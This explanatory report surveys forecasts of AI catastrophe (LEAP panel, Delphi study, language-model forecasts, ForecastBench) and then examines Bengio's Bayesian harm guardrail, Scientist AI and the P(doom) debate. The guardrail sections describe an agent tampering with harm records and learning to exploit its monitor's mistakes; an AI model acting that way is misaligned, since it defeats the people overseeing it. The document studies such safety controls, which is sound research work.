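The Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a standing panel, known as LEAP, about AI since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists (*Introducing LEAP*). The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

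In the panel's ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It also asked for the probability assuming slow progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

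| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. The 5% for 2100 is between the 2022 answers of the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters (about 2%) and its AI experts (12%). The institute recruited different people for the panel, so the difference doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

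Forecasts for smaller disasters were much higher. The median probability of an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Some forecasters thought disasters on this scale would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. After such a disaster, they might lower their probability of a catastrophe, while someone who doubts that governments would respond might raise theirs.

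### What conditional forecasts can locate

A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else has happened. If progress must be either slow or rapid, a person's probabilities should satisfy

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid)

where the vertical line means "assuming". This is the law of total probability, and it shows two places where a disagreement can lie.

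Suppose two people both put the risk at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%. Their overall probabilities are 2.8% and 9.2%. They differ only about how fast AI will progress, so their estimates should be much closer by 2030. Suppose instead that both give rapid progress a 50% chance and put the risk with slow progress at 1%, but one puts the risk with rapid progress at 1% and the other at 30%. Their overall probabilities are 1% and 15.5%. These two disagree about what very capable AI would do, so watching the speed of AI progress won't bring their estimates together.

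In the panel's median forecasts, the risk by 2100 is five times as high if AI progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow. The risk estimates of the sceptical and worried participants of 2023 differed by a factor of more than 160. Disagreement about the speed of AI progress up to 2030 could explain only a small part of such a gap between people whose conditional probabilities are like the panel's.

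The factor of five may also not be due to speed alone. A forecaster may expect rapid progress mostly in worlds where governments don't regulate developers, and some of the extra risk would then come from the lack of regulation. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to trace such connections by asking experts to build simplified networks of informative questions.

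### Why medians need not add up

It is tempting to treat "the median expert" as a person. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a person with the panel's medians for 2030 would have to give rapid progress a 24% chance, since 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is about 0.3%. The medians for 2100 would require 38%. Nobody could consistently hold both. A moderate scenario between the two could explain the mismatch, but medians can fail to add up even without one, and even if every expert is perfectly consistent:

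| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 2% | 30% | 3.4% |
| Second expert | 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Third expert | 80% | 3% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 3.4% |

Each expert's numbers satisfy the law of total probability. But combining the medians for the two scenarios gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, almost twice the median overall risk, because the medians in the bottom row come from three different people.

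Anyone combining such forecasts should therefore do the calculation on each person's answers before aggregating across people. To estimate how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median was 67% with rapid AI progress and about 30% with slow progress.

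A median also doesn't show how far apart the experts are. In the panel's first three surveys, which were mostly about AI's abilities and adoption, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explained little of the disagreement. When the institute compared the expert groups question by question, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce.

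### Three rounds among 272 experts

LEAP's experts can keep disagreeing indefinitely, but Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which gives people repeated chances to reconsider. Their 272 experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers along with anonymous written reasons, and could revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

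Most experts expected "substantial" harm from the typical risk, but after the rounds they still disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. They suggest trying adversarial collaboration instead, although eight weeks of it in 2023 hardly changed the views of sceptical or worried participants.

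Expert estimates for AI with dangerous capabilities still varied widely. They averaged 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval only describes the uncertainty in the average. About 120 experts claimed expertise in this risk, so an interval this wide implies that their individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Some probably answered close to zero and others well above 50%.

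The experts also made forecasts that assumed companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, which lowered the average from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues described these precautions briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. This may explain some of the disagreement about how much precautions would help.

Eighteen of the 24 risks in the study had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. If they were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the risks overlap and probably share causes.

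The Delphi study's averages are far above LEAP's 0.3% for 2030, mainly because the study counted much smaller harms as catastrophic. The choice of experts may also have raised the averages, since each of the 272 rated only risks in their own field, and people may choose a field because it worries them.

### Four language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started collecting forecasts from language models instead of people. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

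The published figure is the unweighted median of the four answers. On September 10, it was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times the median expert's estimates on a similar question.

The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of these can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. The other three models therefore all gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, far above Opus 5.

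Agreement among the three models is probably weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and may find the same forecasts when they search the web. AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that the Persuasion Tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. That could be a coincidence, but the tournament's results are easy to find online.

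The formula for correlated scores gives a sense of the possible effect. If the errors of four models have a correlation of 0.8, they contain about as much evidence as

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 1.2

independent models. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, because measuring the correlation for catastrophes would require knowing the models' errors. Having the same developer doesn't force models to agree, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both come from Anthropic and differ by at least a factor of three. But if all four have learned the same mistake, a narrow range of answers wouldn't reveal it.

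### Parity on ForecastBench

The institute trusts language models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Superforecasters were clearly ahead of the models when the institute introduced the test in *ForecastBench* (2024). They still led in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, contrasted two predictions of when AI would catch up. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two.

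AI caught up on this test within a year. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. About half of the test's questions are generated from data, such as share prices. The rest come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these.

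Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts to today's questions, and agrees that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection seems fair.

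Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price for some questions. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In a recount of 527 forecasters, Dominus (*The copier line*, 2026) found that 442 scored worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both may be excellent forecasters, but their scores on questions with a good market price can't show how well either would do without one.

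Parity on ForecastBench is good evidence that AI can gather current information and turn it into sensible short-term probabilities, but much weaker evidence that 12.3% is a better estimate than 5% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. ForecastBench can rank a new system after 50 days because many of its questions resolve quickly. A catastrophe by 2100 has no reliable market price or long data series, and the answer would be known too late to correct a mistake. The systems with the best ForecastBench results also aren't the ones in AIRO. Cassi's, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines several models' answers.

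### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Researchers can't yet check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome, but they can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one kind of problem, a model reads the inspection log of a machine with one of three possible faults. In separate conversations, it gives the probability of an event, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the event assuming each fault. Multiplying the last two probabilities for each fault and adding the results should give the first.

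GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with direct answers that differed from the combined ones by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove them. Longer reasoning didn't make the models more consistent.

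In all seven models, less consistent answers also tended to be less accurate, partly because two conflicting answers can't both be right. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when the correct answer is unknown.

AIRO could use this test directly. The institute asks each model for its median forecast of AI progress over the next six months, then for the risk if progress is above that median and the risk if it is below. Each case has a 50% chance by definition, so the two risks must average to the model's overall risk. If a model's estimates are 0.5% overall and 0.7% for faster progress, its estimate for slower progress must be 0.3%.

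Potash kept the correct probabilities in the test between 10% and 90%, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle figures like 0.47%. None of AIRO's four models was among the seven tested. Consistency is also weak evidence that a catastrophe forecast is accurate, because Opus 5's 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% could each be part of a perfectly consistent set of beliefs.

### Scoring rare events

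The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare their probabilities with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, those given 20% happen about 20%, and so on. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

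Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, also reward distinguishing rainy days from dry days. Over many ordinary questions, better forecasters get better scores.

Rare events provide too little information for this to work well. Suppose someone has answered 100 comparable and independent questions about possible catastrophes. The probability that no catastrophe happens is 0.997^100, or 74%, if the true rate is 0.3%, and 5% if it is 3%. A record with no catastrophes would therefore favour the lower rate by about 16 to 1, but it would favour 0.03% over 0.3% by only 1.3 to 1. A record with exactly one catastrophe would do little to distinguish 0.3% from 3%, because it has a probability of 22% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one.

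There aren't 100 such questions about AI. Asking the same five-year question 100 times in succession would take 500 years, and if we asked about 100 kinds of AI catastrophe at once, the answers would depend on the same few developments.

Squared error also barely distinguishes such small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, the scores for forecasts of 3% and 0.3% differ by less than 0.001. A logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much more if the catastrophe happens, but that is too late to help anyone decide which forecaster to trust.

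### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the Persuasion Tournament used, rewards people for predicting one another's answers, so their forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome. The idea is that capable people who work on the same question with similar information should reach similar answers. If you expect the others to be careful and honest, your best guess about their answer is your own careful estimate, so you have a reason to work hard even on a question about 2100.

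The weakness is that the scoring rewards agreement with the group, whether or not the group is right. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to believe that the risk is 10% but expects the group's median to be 2%. Under squared error, the best prediction is 2%. If everyone expects everyone else to say 2%, they can all earn the full reward while privately believing something else. The tournament also asked separately for people's own beliefs, which helps, but the scoring doesn't directly reward them for getting those beliefs right.

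LEAP's first survey used a related method. The institute wanted a question it could score in 2030, so it asked what percentage of panellists would then say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched events. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The original version of *Introducing LEAP* wrongly reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

An expected share of votes isn't a probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose two people both think that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 9% of the panel to choose it mistakenly otherwise. The other gives it only a 5% chance but expects 20% to choose it mistakenly. Both should answer 23%:

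0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 9% = 23%

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

Readers spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. The correction also matters for the forecasts of catastrophe, because without it someone might use the 23% as the weight when combining the risks under slow and rapid progress. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, so it is also hard to know what they meant.

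### How wording changes the answer

Even a correctly reported answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the public survey linked to the Persuasion Tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median probability of extinction by a factor of about 750,000.

Experts also gave a higher probability when the question specified a cause. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% in both years. Other researchers got a version that specified the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A catastrophe with a specified cause can't be more probable than the same catastrophe from any cause. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. People tend to choose round numbers, and 5% and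 10% are neighbouring choices, so the real difference in opinion may be smaller than a factor of two.

The 2023 survey found a larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer.

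Precise wording helps people answer the same question, but it can exclude events that most readers would expect to count. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided the suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

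## Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown: Bengio's guardrail

Forecasters who disagree about catastrophe often hold different theories of how AI will develop, and they may not find out who is right until it is too late. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever an AI system is about to act. Several theories may fit everything the system has observed but lead to different predictions about whether the action will hurt anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for such cases, a program that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Developers can't test a model in every possible situation, so the guardrail would check each action just before the system takes it.

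### The average and the worst case

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members each have a theory. The theories all fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' probabilities of harm gives each member an equal vote, so the others can outvote a correct member who is alone in predicting harm. Using the highest probability on the committee is always safe, because the correct member's probability can't exceed it. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail also has to take each theory's posterior into account.

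Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and put the probability that a certain action causes harm at 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 0.87%

A guardrail that used this average with a 1% threshold would allow the action, even if the third theory is true and the action is more likely than not to cause harm.

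For someone who trusts the posteriors, 0.87% is the right number to weigh against the action's benefits. Someone who doesn't trust them that far can use the worst case as an upper limit on the probability of harm, without believing that the true probability is that high. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method for driverless cars, also looks for the least favourable case, but it searches over priors, while Bengio and colleagues keep one prior and search over theories.

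### What independent data can guarantee

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the true theory has a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. Under these assumptions, the true theory's posterior probability approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and after some finite number of them, it becomes and remains the most probable theory.

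From that point on, the guardrail can get a valid upper limit from the theory with the largest value of

posterior × probability of harm

The guardrail chooses the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, called the cautious theory here, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Its posterior is no larger than the true theory's, because the true theory is now the most probable one. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's. In the three-theory example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so the cautious theory is the third and the limit is 60%.

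The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. If an event has a probability of 1% under the true theory and 2% under a rival, it takes about 1,500 observations, on average, for the evidence to favour the true theory by 100 to 1. If two theories predict exactly the same observations and differ only about a kind of harm that has never happened, no amount of data will change the odds that the prior set between them. The worst AI hazards may well be harms of this kind.

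### The credible set

An AI agent's observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it has already done. Bengio and colleagues' second result drops the assumption of independence and also allows theories that make identical predictions. The true theory's posterior may no longer approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never drops below

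δ × (prior of the true theory)

The proof tracks 1/posterior for the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory gives heads a 90% probability, and the two theories have equal priors. Then 1/posterior starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.5/1.4, so 1/posterior rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, 1/posterior falls to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected value after the toss is still 2. In general, the expected value never rises, because observations that count strongly against the true theory rarely happen when it is true.

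Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share that nobody expects to rise. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, people could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. The chance must therefore be 5% or less, so with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

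The guardrail uses this fact to decide which theories to consult. It ranks them from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps are the credible set. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of α or more is in the set. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

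there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory is in the set at every step. Whenever it is, the highest probability of harm in the set is an upper limit on the true one, whatever action the agent is considering.

The three-theory example shows how much depends on α:

| Method | Theories consulted | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Credible set, α = 1 | First | 0.1% |
| Average | All three, weighted by posterior | 0.87% |
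| Credible set, α = 0.05 | First and second | 2% |
| Credible set, α = 0.005 | All three | 60% |

If the theories started with equal priors of 1/3, setting α to 0.05 satisfies the condition only when δ is above 0.15, so the method is guaranteed to work about 85% of the time. Setting α to 0.005 raises this to about 98.5% but also raises the limit from 2% to 60%. Someone who trusts the posteriors would be 99% sure that the 2% limit is high enough, since the probability of harm exceeds 2% only under the third theory. The 85% is lower because that guarantee has to hold whichever of the three theories is true.

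A small α also helps guard against an agent tampering with the records of harm. The system learns about harm from some recording process, and as long as that process works, the theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data. If the agent tampers with the records, the evidence will favour the second theory. Until then, both theories remain in the credible set if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

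### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has up to ten features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. Each pull adds some random noise to the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, each of which is a theory, and the agent starts by treating them as equally probable.

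The agent gets up to 25 pulls and favours arms that it expects to pay well. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms that pay best are therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's most profitable course may be its least safe. Before each pull, a guardrail rules out every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold. These are the results over 10,000 games:

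| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true list, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Averages over the lists | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent explosions at higher ones |
| Uses the cautious theory from the first result | Few explosions, little reward |
| Uses the credible set | With α near 0, few explosions and little reward; with α near 1, frequent explosions |

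Even perfect knowledge didn't make a 10% threshold safe, because the risks add up. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. A limit on the risk of each action therefore has to be far lower than the total risk people are willing to accept.

With middling values of α, the credible set performed about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. That is disappointing for the more complicated method, but the game favoured averaging because the agent's prior was exactly right. The computer drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Pessimism should help most when the prior is badly wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

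In this experiment, a 95% guarantee requires a very small α, below about one in 20,000, because the true list has a prior of 1/1,024. With larger values of α, the limit was still above the true probability much more often than the theorem promises, but it was usually too low for arms with a true explosion chance of 50%. The limit did well overall because of its results on the less dangerous arms, where a guardrail matters least.

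### How the prior comes back

Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability say that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 210 heads and 190 tails, which is an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the 60% theory. If tails later take the lead, the odds will favour the 40% theory. The posterior will keep swinging from near certainty in one false theory to near certainty in the other, however long the tossing continues.

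*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, criticises the guardrail for assuming that the true theory has a positive prior. To verify this, someone would have to check that the system's possible theories include one that is right about harm. The essay argues that this is the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve, and that the guarantee is worthless if the assumption is false.

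The second part of this criticism is mostly right. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

A partial answer to the first part is to include so many theories that nobody needs to check whether the right one is there. Bengio suggested a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's, over every hypothesis that someone could write as a computer program. These should include the right explanation, or at least the best one that humans could think of. But each theory then gets a very small prior, so α has to be very small too.

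Suppose the shortest description of the true theory takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, in the designers' chosen language. Its prior is then about 10^−30, and a 95% guarantee needs α to be below about 4 × 10^−32. Now consider a rival theory that matches the true one on everything observed so far but adds "except that this action will cause a disaster". If the exception takes another 100 bits, the rival's posterior is about 10^−30 times the true theory's. Even if the true theory's posterior is close to 1, that is enough to put the rival in the credible set, so the guardrail blocks the action. Someone could write a similar exception for almost any action, so a guardrail with this guarantee would allow almost nothing. Raising α would allow more actions, but the guarantee would then hold only if the true theory had a higher prior.

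Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is excessive caution, which they suggest a human mentor could help reduce by demonstrating harmless behaviour. Three others require efficient computational methods for estimating the posteriors, searching for a cautious theory before each action, and working with partial explanations, since a complete theory of the world would be too large to use. The fifth is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something that can have a probability.

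The last problem is that a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit its mistakes. Bengio considers missing theories the most dangerous kind of mistake. Wrongly including a theory only makes the guardrail more cautious. But if the network gives a plausible theory almost no probability, researchers who sample from the network will hardly ever see that theory and may not notice that it is missing.

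### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a larger proposal called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, a neural network with no goals of its own that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the ideal target of training as "the predictor that fits the data and has a small description length".

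That ideal is the posterior given a stated prior P₀ and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question and x is what the question assumes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish Pₙ from the true probabilities, P*, which nobody knows. More computing power should bring the Predictor closer to Pₙ, but it can't bring Pₙ closer to P*. They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the available theories and the data, not on the effects those answers might have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data.

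On this approach, every question has one correct probability, but only relative to the prior P₀ and the data Dₙ. Together they determine whether Pₙ for some disaster is below 1%, even if nobody has the computing power to work it out. This is the weaker kind of objectivity that remained after the philosophers' dispute over whether evidence alone fixes a probability. Two laboratories with different priors could build perfect Predictors from the same data and still disagree. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and that choice remains open.

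The system would store measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It would store nearly everything else, including contested claims, only as a report that a particular source made the claim, with the date and place of publication. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the Predictor would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what this sorting must achieve, but not an algorithm for it.

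Storing claims this way should stop the Predictor from treating a statement as true just because many people repeat it, but it doesn't remove the disagreement over priors. If an expert says that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, the evidence is only that the expert said so. The likelihood ratio of that evidence depends on how much more often experts say such things when they are true than when they are false, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn this from. For moral claims, Bengio and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the Predictor will converge on the truth, and they leave it to people to decide what counts as harm.

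### What the safety theorem leaves out

The 2026 paper's main theorem is about whether training could accidentally produce a Predictor that causes serious harm by underestimating danger. The probability of this is at most

C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could show that a proposed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that the value is right.

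Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of the whole pattern would be 10^−20,000. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the probability of this could be close to 1%. It would be a common-cause failure, like the ones that reactor engineers overlooked. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training particularly favours such errors, since a Predictor is never rewarded for the consequences of its answers. That is a reason to expect C to be small,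 but it doesn't show that R is small.

The theorem also measures danger by Pₙ instead of P*. In the three-theory example, the probability of harm under Pₙ is 0.87%. If the third theory is true, the real probability is 60%, but a Predictor that reports 0.87% is still working as designed. The new guardrail also uses these averaged probabilities. It withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm by too large a factor, compared with staying silent. Relying on averages gives up the 2024 guardrail's protection against an improbable theory that turns out to be true, except for any safety margin the developers build into the threshold.

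Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough for Pₙ to recognise the relevant hazards. They also leave out:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse and hostile queries
- a prior or dataset that someone has rigged
- agents that developers build around the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting

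Even if the Predictor matched Pₙ perfectly, many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues have to assume this doesn't happen, or check for it separately in each use.

### Answers that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer. If the system answers 10%, money and effort dwindle and 10% turns out to be right. If it answers 90%, everyone works harder and 90% turns out to be right. An answer of 80% would also be right, but any small deviation would lead away from it. The prior and the data don't determine which of these answers the system should report, and a system that could choose might learn to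 choose the outcome it prefers.

In Scientist AI, the software around the Predictor would make this choice by rules that people have written and audited, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could be correct if people adopted some part of the set and acted on it. Several sets may satisfy this condition, but Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest one, which the system reports.

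To find it, the system starts with what would happen if it gave no answer, which in the example is a 40% chance of success. Announcing 40% would discourage investors a little and lower the chance to 31%. Announcing 31% would lower it further, and the sequence settles at 10%. If the system could only report intervals, and announcing a range never had a stronger effect than announcing some single number within it, the answer would be "10% to 40%". A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives "10% to 90%", which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but less informative. Heitzig leaves open which is better.

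These sets are for forecasts that influence events. They don't represent disagreement about priors, so the startup's interval would be just as wide if everyone had the same prior. But Heitzig suggests that sets could also show how much an answer depends on the prior or on the interpretation of a safety rule. A guardrail could then allow an action, block it or refer it to someone else, depending on the highest probability of harm in the set.

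For the three theories, the credible set with α = 0.005 gives harm probabilities from 0.1% to 60%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold could refer this action to a person, and block only actions whose probability of harm exceeds the threshold under every theory in the set. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a similar rule for systems that learn by imitating people, which ask for help when plausible models disagree about the probabilities. Referring actions to a person would reduce the number of harmless actions that the guardrail blocks, but if α is very small, people would have to review almost every action the system proposed.

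## Ranges instead of single numbers: the case against P(doom)

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements the next day. By the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, and the public was arguing about P(doom), the AI industry's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

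The 10% estimate lost some context as it spread. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger had called the current risk low. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticised the estimate for having no data behind it, but gave its deadline as 2030 instead of 2036. Assuming a constant rate, that mistake would raise the annual risk from about 1% to 2.4%.

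In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such numbers are for. He points out that we usually hold forecasters to account by defining the outcome, setting a deadline and waiting, which can't work if the outcome is everyone's death. Many forecasts serve as small talk or bids for attention, and even an accurate one may not help. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't consider that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. P(doom) has the same weakness, because a 10% risk from cyberattacks on power and water supplies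 would call for different precautions than a 10% risk from an AI takeover.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already made a more detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using these probabilities, but not to forecasting extinction as research, and they accept that a unique event can have a probability. They argue that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and they see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

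Inductive estimates rely on past cases. Car insurers can make good ones, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deductive estimates rely on a trusted model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to work out from them how often a huge one should happen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

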